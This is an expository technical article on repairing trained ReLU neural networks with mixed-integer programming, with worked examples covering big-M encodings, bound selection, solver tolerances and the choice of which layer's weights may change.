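# Repairing Neural Networks with Integer Programming, Alone and Combined with Other Repair Methods

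## What repairing a neural network means

Neural network repair means changing a trained network so that it meets a requirement it breaks, while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. The requirement may concern safety, as with a network that advises pilots which way to turn when another aircraft comes close, or fairness, as with a network that scores credit applications. Some repair methods train the network further on the cases it got wrong. Others write the repair as an optimisation problem and pass it to a solver, which looks for new weights that provably meet the requirement and can sometimes prove that no allowed change would meet it. Integer programming, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, is a standard tool for finding exact solutions to problems with on/off choices, and ReLU networks contain many of these because each ReLU unit is either active or inactive.

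### Layers, weights and linear pieces

A feed-forward network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers by passing them through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds the results and a constant (its bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases. The activation function that matters most here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A neuron is "on" if its sum is positive and "off" otherwise.

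*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses an example network with a single input x that is small enough to check by hand. For inputs between 0 and 2, only two of its hidden neurons (those between input and output) affect the output. These are a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 1), and the output is y = b − a. Between 0 and 1, b is off, so the output is −x, which falls in a straight line. Between 1 and 2, both neurons are on, so the output is (x − 1) − x, which stays at −1.

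Larger ReLU networks behave the same way. Once we know which neurons are on and which are off (the activation pattern), each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged, so the whole network computes a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, a polytope with flat sides. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, though in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially with the network's size.

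### Stating the requirement

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter) defines a specification as a set of inputs X and a set of permitted outputs Y. A network meets the specification if every input in X gives an output in Y.

X may be a finite list of inputs, in which case the repair is called point repair. For the small network above, Sotoudeh and Thakur require an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and one between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The network gives −0.5 and −1, so it fails both requirements. For an image classifier, the list might contain misclassified photographs, and the requirement for each would be that the correct class score at least as high as every other class.

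X may also be a continuous region, in which case the task is region repair. For the same network, Sotoudeh and Thakur also require an output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Sampling cannot establish this, because the interval contains infinitely many inputs. In their more practical example, a network must give the same classification to every point on the line from a clean image of a handwritten digit to the fogged version.

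A fairness requirement compares a network's decisions on different inputs. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) requires the same decision for people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender or age, and can optionally let their other attributes differ slightly too. In its numerical example, the protected attribute runs from 0 to 8, the other attribute may differ by at most 1, and an output of 0 or more means a positive decision. The network gives 0.2 for a person with attributes (4, 0) and −0.6 for a person with (8, 1), so it violates the requirement. It also gives −0.6 for (8, 0), which differs from (4, 0) only in the protected attribute.

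Either decision is acceptable as long as the two agree, so a repair may move the whole group to 0 or above, or move the whole group below 0. A list of linear inequalities cannot express either-or conditions like this, which is one reason for using integer variables. Sotoudeh and Thakur had the same difficulty with an aircraft requirement that permitted either of two advisories. They avoided it by choosing one of the two in advance for each point, which is stricter than the requirement.

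### Why further training gives no guarantee

Retraining runs the training again on the original data plus corrected examples. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and continues training on a small set of corrected examples. Both use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower an average error. The average can be low even when a few cases are still wrong. Ma and colleagues point out that these methods may fail even on the pairs of people used for the repair. Nothing in either method prevents the network's other behaviour from changing.

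Retraining can also be impractical, because the original data may be private or lost, and retraining even a modest image network can take days or weeks. If gradient descent fails, that doesn't rule out success with other settings, such as a different learning rate.

Fine-tuning often fixes the listed cases. When Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, it corrected all 752 difficult photographs they gave it, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 13 to 15 percentage points. The result was worse on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, where errors on the sampled repair points rose from 3 to 181 and the network also got wrong 650 of 5,466 other inputs that it had previously got right. A gentler variant, which changed one layer, penalised large changes and stopped early, barely reduced SqueezeNet's accuracy on ordinary images but raised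 its accuracy on the difficult photographs only from about 18% to at most 28%.

These were baselines in a paper that proposed a rival method, and their settings came from a small manual search. More tuning might well improve the results, but even better results would come without a guarantee.

### Properties of a repair

A repair method is sound, or provable, if every network it returns meets the specification. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because even a useless network can meet a specification. For example, a network that always outputs −0.6 satisfies the region requirement above, and one that rejects everybody satisfies a requirement to treat everybody alike.

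This is why repair methods often aim for minimality. A minimal repair makes the smallest weight change under some measure, such as the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object that weight change may be a poor proxy for change in behaviour, and the small network is an example. Raising the weight from x into neuron b from 1 to 2 changes the output at x = 2 from −1 to 1. Raising b's bias from −1 to 0, a change of the same size, changes the output by at most 1 for any x between 0 and 2. Fu and Li therefore minimise the largest change in the output, by adding a small patch network that acts almost only on the faulty region.

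Drawdown is the loss of correct behaviour on other inputs. A sound and minimal repair can still cause drawdown, because the proof covers only the inputs in the specification. Generalisation is how far the repair also corrects similar faults outside the specification. A repair can generalise without being sound. After fine-tuning, the aircraft network failed on points it had been trained on, but fewer similar faults remained than after Sotoudeh and Thakur's provable method (216 of 5,466, against 290).

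A complete method finds a repair whenever one exists within the changes allowed. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm is complete in this sense because it either finds the smallest change to one chosen layer of a modified version of the network or proves that no change to that layer will work. With all 752 photographs, it repaired seven of SqueezeNet's ten candidate layers, proved that two could not be repaired, and ran out of time on one. Fu and Li list the same method as incomplete, which is also fair, presumably because a repair may exist elsewhere in the network. Similarly, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes the exhaustive variant of ReachECO, a recent method for controllers, as complete relative to its approximation of the states the system can reach.

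### Linear programs, integer variables and branch-and-bound

A linear program (LP) consists of unknowns, linear inequalities they must satisfy, and a linear objective to minimise or maximise. Known algorithms solve LPs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some unknowns to be whole numbers. An unknown restricted to 0 or 1 is a binary variable, which can record whether a neuron is on or which of two permitted advisories holds. If the objective has squared terms, as the sum of squared weight changes does, the problem becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP).

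Requiring variables to be whole numbers makes a linear program (LP) much harder to solve. In *Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, a set of lecture slides, Larrosa, Oliveras and Rodríguez-Carbonell (2025) note that integer programming is NP-hard and has no known polynomial-time algorithm, and that even small problems may be hard. Dropping the whole-number requirement gives an easy LP, called the relaxation, but rounding its solution does not work in general. In one of their examples, the relaxation's optimum is (4, 4.5), while the true optimum is (1, 2).

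The usual remedy is branch-and-bound. The teaching exercise *Branch-and-Bound Example 2* maximises 5x₁ + 8x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 and 5x₁ + 9x₂ ≤ 45, where x₁ and x₂ are non-negative integers. Each row below is one linear program (LP).

| Extra conditions | Best point of the LP | Value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2.25, 3.75) | 41.25 | split on x₁ |
| x₁ ≥ 3 | (3, 3) | 39 | whole numbers: best so far |
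| x₁ ≤ 2 | (2, 3.89) | 41.11 | split on x₂ |
| x₁ ≤ 2, x₂ ≤ 3 | (2, 3) | 34 | worse than 39: discard |
| x₁ ≤ 2, x₂ ≥ 4 | (1.8, 4) | 41 | split on x₁ |
| x₁ = 2, x₂ ≥ 4 | none | – | impossible: discard |
| x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ 4 | (1, 4.44) | 40.56 | split on x₂ |
| x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ = 4 | (1, 4) | 37 | worse than 39: discard |
| x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ 5 | (0, 5) | 40 | new best; no branches left |

Each LP value is an upper bound on every whole-number solution in its branch, so the solver can discard a branch whose bound is no better than a solution it already has. This pruning makes the method usable. In the worst case, the solver still has to check every combination of the binary variables, and each added variable doubles the number of combinations.

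A finished search proves its result. If the solver rules out every branch without finding a solution, none exists, which is how a repair method built on a MILP can be complete. If time runs out first, the solver may still have found a valid solution and a limit on how much better any other could be. After the first split above, for example, the best solution found has a value of 39, and no solution can exceed 41. A repair obtained by stopping early is sound, but it has not been proven minimal.

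### Verifying a network and repairing it

Verification leaves the network unchanged and looks for an input that breaks the specification. Boetius and colleagues pose this as minimising, over inputs, a score that is negative whenever the output falls outside the permitted set. For the small network, whose output must not fall below −0.8 for inputs from 0.5 to 1.5, the minimum score is −0.2, at x = 1, so that input is a counterexample. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, treat the general problem as a mixed-integer program and apply branch-and-bound to it. In the version that *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes, the verifier replaces ReLUs with looser linear constraints, computes a lower bound on the score, and splits the problem further wherever that bound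 is not positive.

In repair the weights are unknown as well, and the task is to find weights such that *every* input in the set gives a permitted output. Wurm (2026), in the single-author preprint *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, attributes the difference in arithmetic between verification and repair to multiplication. In verification the weights are constants, so each neuron's sum is linear in the unknowns. In repair, unknowns are multiplied together. For example, if q is the weight from x into neuron b and v is the weight from b to the output, the output contains the term v·q·x.

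Verifying a ReLU network is hard (co-NP-complete), but a single counterexample is enough to show that the network violates its specification. Wurm places repair one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy if the new weights must come from a finite grid. If the weights can take any real value, he places it in a class defined using polynomial equations over the real numbers. Both results are upper bounds, and he conjectures, without proof, that repair is as hard as these bounds allow.

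No products of unknowns remain if the repairer works with a finite list of inputs and lets only one layer's weights change. The on/off switches may remain, because a new weight in a hidden layer can turn a neuron on at an input where it used to be off.

### The choices a repairer makes

Repair starts with a specification, such as the earlier two-point one, which requires the output to be between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5 and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5.

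Next the repairer decides which weights may change and how to measure the change, here by the sum of the absolute changes. If only the two output weights may change, no neuron can switch on or off and the problem is an LP. The smallest repair moves the weight on a from −1 to −1.6 and the weight on b from 1 to 4.4, a total change of 4. It also raises the output at x = 2, where no error had been reported, from −1 to 1.2.

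If the repairer instead lets only the two weights from x into a and b change, no repair exists. If b stays off at x = 0.5, its new weight can be at most 2, but the condition at x = 1.5 requires at least 2.13. If b turns on at x = 0.5, the two conditions contradict each other. If b's bias can change too, there is a repair of total size 1.9, with weights of 1.6 and 2.2 and a bias of −1.1. This repair moves the output at x = 2 only to 0.1.

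These decisions largely determine the choice of solver. An LP solver was enough for the output weights, but the hidden weights required a MILP solver to search over the on/off cases.

The last step is to check the repaired network in the form in which it will run. Both repairs above put the outputs at exactly −0.8 and −0.2, the limits of what the specification permits, and a solver that minimises change will tend to stop there. Repair tools commonly search over continuous weights and then round the result, and Wurm argues that rounding changes the problem. A proof about the unrounded weights does not cover the rounded ones, so the check has to come after rounding.

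## Writing a repair as a mixed-integer program

Repairing a hidden layer exactly means solving for both the new weights and the values they produce inside the network on each listed input. Linear constraints encode the specification, and binary variables indicate whether each affected ReLU is on or off.

### A repair small enough to solve by hand

The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1.1) has one input and two hidden units. Between 0 and 1.1, only the first unit is on and the output equals x. Above 1.1, the second unit cancels any further increase, so the output stays at 1.1. Suppose the specification requires y ≤ 0.5 at x = 2 and y ≥ 0.9 at x = 1. The network outputs 1.1 and 1 at these points, so it fails the first condition and meets the second, which is included to keep the repair from breaking a correct output.

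The repairer frees the second unit's weight w (now 1) and bias b (now −1.1) and freezes everything else. At x = 2 the first unit outputs 2, so the second unit's output there, h₂, must be at least 1.5. At x = 1 the first unit outputs 1, so the second unit's output h₁ can be at most 0.1.

Meeting both conditions requires changing both the weight and the bias. With w still at 1, the condition at x = 2 needs b ≥ −0.5, while the condition at x = 1 needs b ≤ −0.9. With b still at −1.1, w would have to be at least 1.3 and at most 1.2. The aim is to make |w − 1| + |b + 1.1| as small as possible.

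Absolute values are not linear, so the standard method is to add two unknowns p and q, require −p ≤ w − 1 ≤ p and −q ≤ b + 1.1 ≤ q, and minimise p + q. At the minimum, p and q equal the two absolute changes. The remaining constraints must make h₁ equal ReLU(w + b) and h₂ equal ReLU(2w + b).

### Encoding a ReLU with one binary variable

Write z for a neuron's weighted sum, h for its output, and φ for a binary variable that is 1 if the neuron is on. Suppose also that z is certain to lie between two known numbers, a negative L and a positive U. Four linear inequalities then force h to equal ReLU(z). Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, give them in this form:

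| Inequality | When φ = 1 | When φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 |
| h ≥ z | h ≥ z | h ≥ z |
| h ≤ z − L(1 − φ) | h ≤ z | no effect |
| h ≤ Uφ | no effect | h ≤ 0 |

When φ = 1, the second and third rows force h to equal z, and the first row then requires z to be at least 0. When φ = 0, the first and last rows force h to equal 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. The last two inequalities are big-M constraints, which the binary variable φ switches on or off, with −L and U serving as the large constant M.

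The encoding is older than its use on neural networks. Plate and colleagues trace the first detailed comparison of formulations of max(0, x) to a 2014 study of sewers, which used the function to describe overflow. Verification and repair use the same four inequalities and differ only in which quantities are unknown.

To get L and U for the example, let each parameter change by at most 1, so that w lies between 0 and 2 and b between −2.1 and −0.1. At x = 1 the sum w + b then lies between −2.1 and 1.9, and at x = 2 the sum 2w + b lies between −2.1 and 3.9. The constraints on the second unit are:

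- at x = 1: h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ w + b, h₁ ≤ w + b + 2.1(1 − φ₁), h₁ ≤ 1.9φ₁, and h₁ ≤ 0.1 from the specification;
- at x = 2: h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 2w + b, h₂ ≤ 2w + b + 2.1(1 − φ₂), h₂ ≤ 3.9φ₂, and h₂ ≥ 1.5 from the specification.

Two binary variables allow four on/off combinations, few enough to go through by hand:

| Second unit at x = 1 | Second unit at x = 2 | Smallest repair | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
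| on or off | off | none, since h₂ would be 0 | – |
| off | on | w = 1.5, b = −1.5 | 0.9 |
| on | on | w = 1.4, b = −1.3 | 0.6 |

The best repair raises the weight w by 0.4, to 1.4, and lowers the bias b by 0.2, to −1.3. No smaller repair works. Subtracting the condition w + b ≤ 0.1 from 2w + b ≥ 1.5 gives w ≥ 1.4, and the first condition then requires b ≤ −1.3. The limit of 1 on each change does not exclude a better repair, because any repair that exceeds the limit has a total change above 1, while this one has a total change of 0.6.

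This repair switches the second unit on at x = 1, where its sum rises from −0.1 to 0.1. A linear program that kept the network's on/off pattern would have excluded this repair and returned the one of size 0.9. The outputs are now exactly 0.9 and 0.5. The output at x = 3, which the specification does not constrain, drops from 1.1 to 0.1.

### Getting the bounds right

The bounds L and U must hold for every setting of the weights that the program allows, so bounds computed for the original network, such as those left over from verifying it, are not valid here.

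In the example, the second unit's original sum at x = 1 is −0.1. A repairer who concluded that the unit is always off there and dropped its binary variable would get the repair of size 0.9 and a false certificate that it is minimal. At x = 2 the original sum is 0.9. A repairer who therefore set U to 1 would cap h₂ at 1, below the 1.5 that the specification requires, and the solver would report that no repair exists.

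If the bounds are too narrow, the method is therefore no longer guaranteed to find the smallest repair, or to find a repair whenever one exists. It remains sound, because the four inequalities still force h to equal ReLU(z) in any solution the solver finds.

Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, obtain their bounds by limiting how far each weight may move and applying interval arithmetic. If vᵢ is the i-th value entering the free layer, the upper bound U multiplies each positive vᵢ by its largest allowed weight and each negative vᵢ by its smallest, sums the products, and adds the largest allowed bias. The lower bound swaps largest and smallest throughout. Any negative endpoints of these ranges are then set to zero, since a ReLU never outputs a negative number, before the ranges pass forward through each later layer,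 whose weights are constants.

Interval arithmetic takes little computation but gives loose bounds, because it treats neurons as independent even when they cannot all be large at once. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. Plate and colleagues report that the error compounds from layer to layer, so the bounds typically grow exponentially with depth.

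Loose bounds are valid, but they slow the search. Branch-and-bound starts from the relaxation, where φ can be fractional and h can therefore exceed ReLU(z). In the example, the unrepaired unit has a sum of 0.9 at x = 2. With L = −2.1, U = 3.9 and φ = 0.5, the inequalities allow h₂ to be as large as 1.95. This exceeds the required 1.5, so the unrepaired network satisfies the relaxed program and the solver's first lower bound on the total change is 0.

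Once the solver has a repair of size 0.6, it can limit each change to 0.6, which narrows the range of the sum to between −0.9 and 2.7. The same calculation then allows only 1.35, and the lower bound rises to 0.1. The difference hardly matters in a problem this small, since h₂ ≥ 1.5 forces φ₂ to be 1 anyway, but in a large problem a weak lower bound lets the solver discard few branches.

Experiments on networks with fixed weights support the same conclusion. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) finds that removing connections from a trained network narrows the gap between L and U, and links the tighter bounds to a stronger relaxation and faster branch-and-bound. Pruning also leaves fewer variables and constraints, so the speed-up is not due to the bounds alone.

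Methods that take more computation give tighter bounds. One such method solves two auxiliary optimisation problems for each neuron, one to minimise its sum and one to maximise it. If the resulting bounds show that the sum is always positive or always negative, the neuron is stable and needs no binary variable.

Another option is to replace the big-M inequalities themselves. Plate and colleagues describe an extended formulation that gives the tightest possible relaxation of each single neuron but requires extra variables. Its inventors found that it did not significantly reduce solving time. Intermediate versions do better in some applications. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that big-M remains popular because it is simple, and that its tractability depends on the values of L and U.

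A repairer therefore has to choose the limit on weight changes carefully, because a large limit loosens every bound after the free layer, while a small one may exclude every repair that exists. If the solver finds no repair within the limit, there may still be one that needs larger changes.

### When a large M breaks the guarantee

An oversized M wastes time, and it can also admit solutions that the constraint was meant to exclude, because solvers round numbers and accept small violations. *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, in the documentation of the widely used commercial solver Gurobi, gives the default tolerances. A constraint may be off by 10⁻⁶, and a variable counts as whole if it is within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number. The documentation's example is the constraint x ≤ 10⁶y, with y binary. Here y = 0.0000099999 counts as 0 but allows x to reach 9.999. If the modeller knows that x never exceeds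 1,000 and writes x ≤ 10³y instead, the same y allows x to reach only about 0.01.

The same leak can produce a false repair. Suppose someone sets L to −10⁶ and U to 10⁶ in the example to be safe. In the unrepaired network, the sum at x = 2 is 0.9. If φ₂ is 0.9999994, the solver counts it as 1, but the third inequality allows h₂ to be 0.9 + 10⁶ × 0.0000006 = 1.5. The program could therefore accept the unrepaired network as a repair of size 0. With L = −2.1, the same tolerance lets h₂ exceed the true value by at most about 0.00002.

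When a modeller can't tighten M, Gurobi suggests an indicator constraint, which encodes the implication directly (if y = 0, then x = 0). This may give more accurate solutions but often takes longer to solve. With either encoding, running the repaired network on the listed inputs would expose the kind of error described above and would take almost no compute.

### Strict inequalities and either-or requirements

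Some requirements are strict, such as in the fairness example of Ma and colleagues, where a negative decision means an output below 0. Gurobi does not accept strict inequalities, for two reasons. First, a best solution may not exist. If the worked example required y < 0.5 at x = 2, repairs of size 0.61, 0.601 and 0.6001 would all be possible, but one of size 0.6 would not, so there would be no smallest repair. Second, a solver with tolerances cannot distinguish x < a from x ≤ a.

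The remedy is to replace y < 0 with y ≤ −m, where m is an explicit margin larger than the solver's tolerances. *Strict inequalities*, from the documentation of YALMIP, a modelling tool for MATLAB, warns that these tolerances make a tiny margin ineffective.

Margins also make the repair larger. Requiring a margin of 0.01 on both conditions of the worked example gives w = 1.42 and b = −1.33, a total change of 0.65 instead of 0.6. In return, the repair still holds after some rounding. Rounding both parameters to three decimal places would change the output at x = 2 by at most 0.0015, well within the margin.

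Binary variables can also express either-or requirements, such as the fairness requirement that two people receive the same decision. Let y₁ and y₂ be the network's outputs for them, let L and U now bound those outputs, and add one binary variable β with two constraints for each person:

- yᵢ ≥ L(1 − β)
- yᵢ ≤ −m + (U + m)β

If β = 1, both outputs must be at least 0 and both people get the positive decision. If β = 0, both outputs must be at most −m and both people get the negative one. The solver picks the value of β that needs the smaller change. Majd and colleagues allow requirements with any number of alternatives, as long as each is linear.

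### Why only one layer is free

The worked example stayed linear because the values entering the free unit were known. They were the inputs, 1 and 2, so the unit's sums were w + b and 2w + b. The same holds at any depth. No weight before the free layer changes, so we can compute the values that enter it by running the network on a listed input up to that layer. Each neuron in the free layer then computes a sum of unknown weights times known numbers. In later layers, the incoming values are unknown but the weights are known, so every product still has a constant factor.

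The position of the free layer also determines where binary variables appear. Neurons before it need no encoding, since their values are already known. Each hidden neuron in the free layer or a later layer needs one binary variable per listed input unless it is stable, so the number of binary variables grows quickly with the length of the list. If the output layer is free, there are none, because no ReLU follows it.

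If two layers are free, the constraints again contain products of unknowns. Suppose the repairer also frees the second unit's output weight, writing the output as y = ReLU(x) − c·h. The condition at x = 1 becomes c·h₁ ≤ 0.1. Both c = 1 with h₁ = 0.1 and c = 0.1 with h₁ = 1 meet it. Halfway between them, c and h₁ are both 0.55, and their product is about 0.30, which violates the condition. With linear constraints, any point on a straight line between two solutions is also a solution, and LP methods depend on this. Each further free layer adds another unknown factor to the products.

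Biases are an exception, because a bias is added to the sum and isn't multiplied by anything in its own layer. The repairer can therefore also free the biases of later layers and keep every constraint linear. Freeing a bias in an earlier layer would not work, because the inputs to the layer with free weights would no longer be constants.

The fixed-input argument applies beyond small ReLU networks. *WARP* (2026) repairs Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, by changing the weights of one dense layer just before the final classification layer. The Transformer blocks below it stay frozen, so each repair sample reaches the layer as a fixed list of numbers. A nonlinear activation follows the layer. *WARP* approximates the effect of a weight change linearly, solves a quadratic program, and repeats, rather than encoding the activation with binary variables. The constraints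 require positive margins on the samples under repair and preserve the predictions on a second set. Because the linear approximation can be wrong, the guarantee depends on the margins the repaired network actually achieves.

Freeing only one layer at a time rules out some repairs. Even when changing one layer is enough, the smallest such change may be larger than a change spread over several layers.

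### What to minimise

The worked example minimised the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm). The program can instead minimise the largest single change, which needs only one extra unknown, δ. It then minimises δ subject to −δ ≤ Δᵢ ≤ δ for every change Δᵢ. Both objectives are linear, and Sotoudeh and Thakur offer either one. Minimising the sum of squared changes would make the objective quadratic.

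With both conditions in force, all three measures pick the same repair in the worked example. They differ if the condition at x = 1 is left out:

| Minimised | w | b | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 1.3 | −1.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Largest single change | 1.2 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sum of squared changes | 1.24 | −0.98 | 0.5 | 0.74 |

Minimising the L1 norm changes only the weight, because at x = 2 a change to the weight has twice the effect of an equal change to the bias. Minimising the largest change spreads the change evenly between the weight and the bias. All three repairs push the output at x = 1 below 0.9, so none of these measures preserved the answer that the second condition was meant to protect.

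The L1 norm is still used, for example in the 2026 fairness method of Ma and colleagues, which minimises it over the weights and biases of the final layer. Because the norm tends to leave most weights unchanged, it can also show which neurons are worth changing. In *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) added an L1 term to the repair of a 64-neuron layer and used the result to select a few neurons. Repairing only those reached an objective value of 42.99 in 30 minutes, against 40.29 in 6 hours for the whole layer. The 30 minutes exclude the selection, which required solving the full problem with the extra term.

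Wurm limits the number of parameters that change, regardless of the size of each change. This needs a binary variable sᵢ for each parameter, with −Msᵢ ≤ Δᵢ ≤ Msᵢ and a cap on the sum of the sᵢ. A cap of 1 would make the worked example infeasible, because changing only the weight or only the bias is not enough.

All of these objectives measure change in the weights. The alternative is to measure the network's behaviour, by adding ordinary training examples to the program and minimising the network's error on them.

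### Minimising the training loss: Majd and colleagues, 2021

Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*. They minimise E + δ, where E is the sum of squared differences between the repaired network's outputs and their targets, and δ is the largest change to any weight or bias in the free layer. The samples come from both the original training domain and the region under repair. The specification is a set of linear constraints on the outputs for samples in the repair region. When a hidden layer is free, the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP), because the outputs are linear in the unknowns, which makes the squared error quadratic, and the ReLUs add binary variables.

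Their ReLU encoding looks slightly different from the one above. They write each neuron's sum z as the difference of two non-negative parts, h − s, and require that either h or s be zero. If s is zero, the neuron is on and outputs z. If h is zero, the neuron is off and s equals the size of the negative sum. A modelling package then turns the either-or condition into ordinary constraints, using big-M or the convex-hull reformulation, and Gurobi solves the result.

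When the targets conflict with the specification, the constraints take precedence. If the targets in the worked example are the original outputs, 1 at x = 1 and 1.1 at x = 2, then E cannot fall below 0.6² = 0.36, because the specification caps the second output at 0.5. Many repairs reach that value, including w = 1.5 with b = −1.5 and w = 2 with b = −2.5. The outputs of these two repairs match at x = 1 and x = 2 but differ at x = 3, where they are 0 and −0.5. Both therefore have the same loss on the two samples, but δ favours the first.

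Adding δ to E changes the answer again. The minimum of E + δ is 0.37 + 0.4 = 0.77, at w = 1.4 and b = −1.3, which is the repair with the smallest weight change. At w = 1.5 and b = −1.5, the sum is 0.36 + 0.5 = 0.86. With ten training examples at x = 1 instead of one, the minimum would move to w = 1.45 and b = −1.4. E is a sum over samples and δ is a single number, so the balance between them depends on how many samples the repairer includes.

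Majd and colleagues tried the method on four tasks:

| Task | Hidden layers | Samples | Free layer | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating points by 45° | 2 of 3 neurons | 200 | first hidden | 0.391 |
| | | | second hidden | 0.441 |
| | | | output | 0.761 |
| Predicting a robot arm's position | 3 of 20 neurons | 500 | third hidden | 0.576 |
| | | | output | 0.802 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 6 of 50 neurons | two groups of faulty inputs | output | 0.000098 and 0.00114 |
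| Steering a mobile robot | 2 of 10 neurons | 100 trajectories | output | 2.45 |

In the rotation task, the repair had to move every output into a diamond-shaped area. Freeing a hidden layer gave a lower prediction error than freeing the output layer, and the choice of hidden layer made little difference to the error. Repairing the later hidden layer was faster because it involves fewer binary variables. The weight changes were also smaller in the hidden layers, but they are not directly comparable with those in the output layer because a change in a hidden layer passes through more weights before it reaches the output.

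The second network predicts the hand position of a six-jointed industrial arm from its joint angles. The constraint kept the predicted position out of a space where a person might be working, and the hidden-layer repair was again more accurate than the output-layer one. The experiment shows that the solver can impose such a limit on 500 samples. The repair does not make the arm safer by itself, because it changes the predicted position and not where the joint angles put the hand.

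The aircraft network selects the advisory with the lowest score, and in the chosen region only "clear of conflict" and "weak left" were permitted. The verifier Marabou found the inputs that broke this rule. As written, the constraint puts both permitted scores below the other three. Putting either one below the other three would be enough, but that is an either-or condition, and the 2021 formulation accepts only linear constraints. The method corrected both groups of inputs, in separate repairs, with very small changes.

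The mobile robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle that was not there when its controller was trained. The safety condition, taken from control theory, uses a function h of the robot's position that is negative inside the obstacle. The robot stays out if its commands never let h fall too fast relative to h's current value. This condition is nonlinear in the robot's position and heading, but at a listed sample these are known numbers and only the commands are unknown, so it becomes a linear constraint on the network's output. A second constraint, which the repair could violate where it conflicted with safety, kept the robot moving towards the goal. In simulation, the repaired controller slowed the robot near the obstacle and steered it round.

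Only the hidden-layer repairs in the first two tasks used binary variables. In the aircraft and robot tasks, the repair adjusted the output layer, so the problem was an ordinary quadratic program. The integer part of the method was therefore tested only on networks with at most 60 hidden neurons. In all four tasks, the constraints apply only at the listed samples, so the program guarantees nothing at other inputs. However, the rotation and arm requirements were meant to hold over the whole input domain, and the simulated robot passes through states between the samples.

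## Choosing which weights may change

The choice of free weights determines whether the solver needs binary variables, whether a repair exists, how small the repair can be, and which other inputs it affects.

### The output layer

Changing only the output layer's weights gives the easiest problem, but each output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, plus a bias. If one listed input has hidden values halfway between those of two others, its output will be halfway between theirs, whatever the weights. So a specification that requires an output of at most 1 for the outer two inputs and at least 3 for the middle one cannot be met by changing the output layer alone.

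Majd and colleagues tried to repair a controller for a prosthetic ankle so that the ankle angle would be at most 1 or at least 3 whenever the thigh angle was between −2 and −0.5. No output-layer weights achieved this on the repair samples, but letting the weights in an earlier layer change did.

Changing the weight from hidden neuron h to one output affects that output on every input where h is on, but not the other outputs. Changing an output's bias affects that output on every input.

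### One hidden layer

Changing the weights in a hidden layer can switch a neuron on at one input and off at another, so it can separate inputs that the output layer cannot. However, this requires more binary variables, and the change passes through every later layer and can move all the outputs at once. If only the weights into a single neuron change, the outputs stay the same for every input where that neuron is off both before and after the repair.

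Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, use an ordinary verifier to find the smallest change to one layer. A verifier searches for inputs, not weights, so they build a second network whose inputs are the weight changes.

Their example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, with no biases. The weighted sums at the hidden neurons are x₁ − 2x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂. The network's outputs are h₁ − h₂ and h₂ − h₁, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the hidden neurons. At the input (3, 4), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2, so the network outputs −2 and 2 and predicts label 2. The repair should make it predict label 1.

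Suppose the hidden layer is free, with changes a₁ and a₂ to the first neuron's weights and b₁ and b₂ to the second's. At (3, 4) the two sums become

- 3a₁ + 4a₂ − 5
- 3b₁ + 4b₂ + 2

These are the sums of an ordinary ReLU layer with inputs a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, weights of 3 and 4, and biases of −5 and 2. The original output layer follows unchanged. The verifier searches for an input with every entry between −δ and δ that makes the new network's first output the largest. Any such input is a repair in which no weight changes by more than δ.

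Each query returns yes or no, so a binary search over δ narrows down the size of the smallest repair. If label 1 must lead by at least 0.1, the queries δ = 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625 return yes, no, yes and no. The smallest repair is therefore between 0.625 and 0.75, at about 0.72. If a draw counts as success instead, as it does in the paper's version of this example, a change of 0.29 is enough, because it switches both hidden neurons off and makes both outputs 0.

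When several inputs are listed, the new network contains a separate copy of the free layer and all later layers for each input, and all the copies share the same weight changes. Verification time can grow exponentially with network size, so verification quickly becomes slow as the list grows. The result is provably minimal, up to the tolerance of the binary search, but only among changes to the chosen layer.

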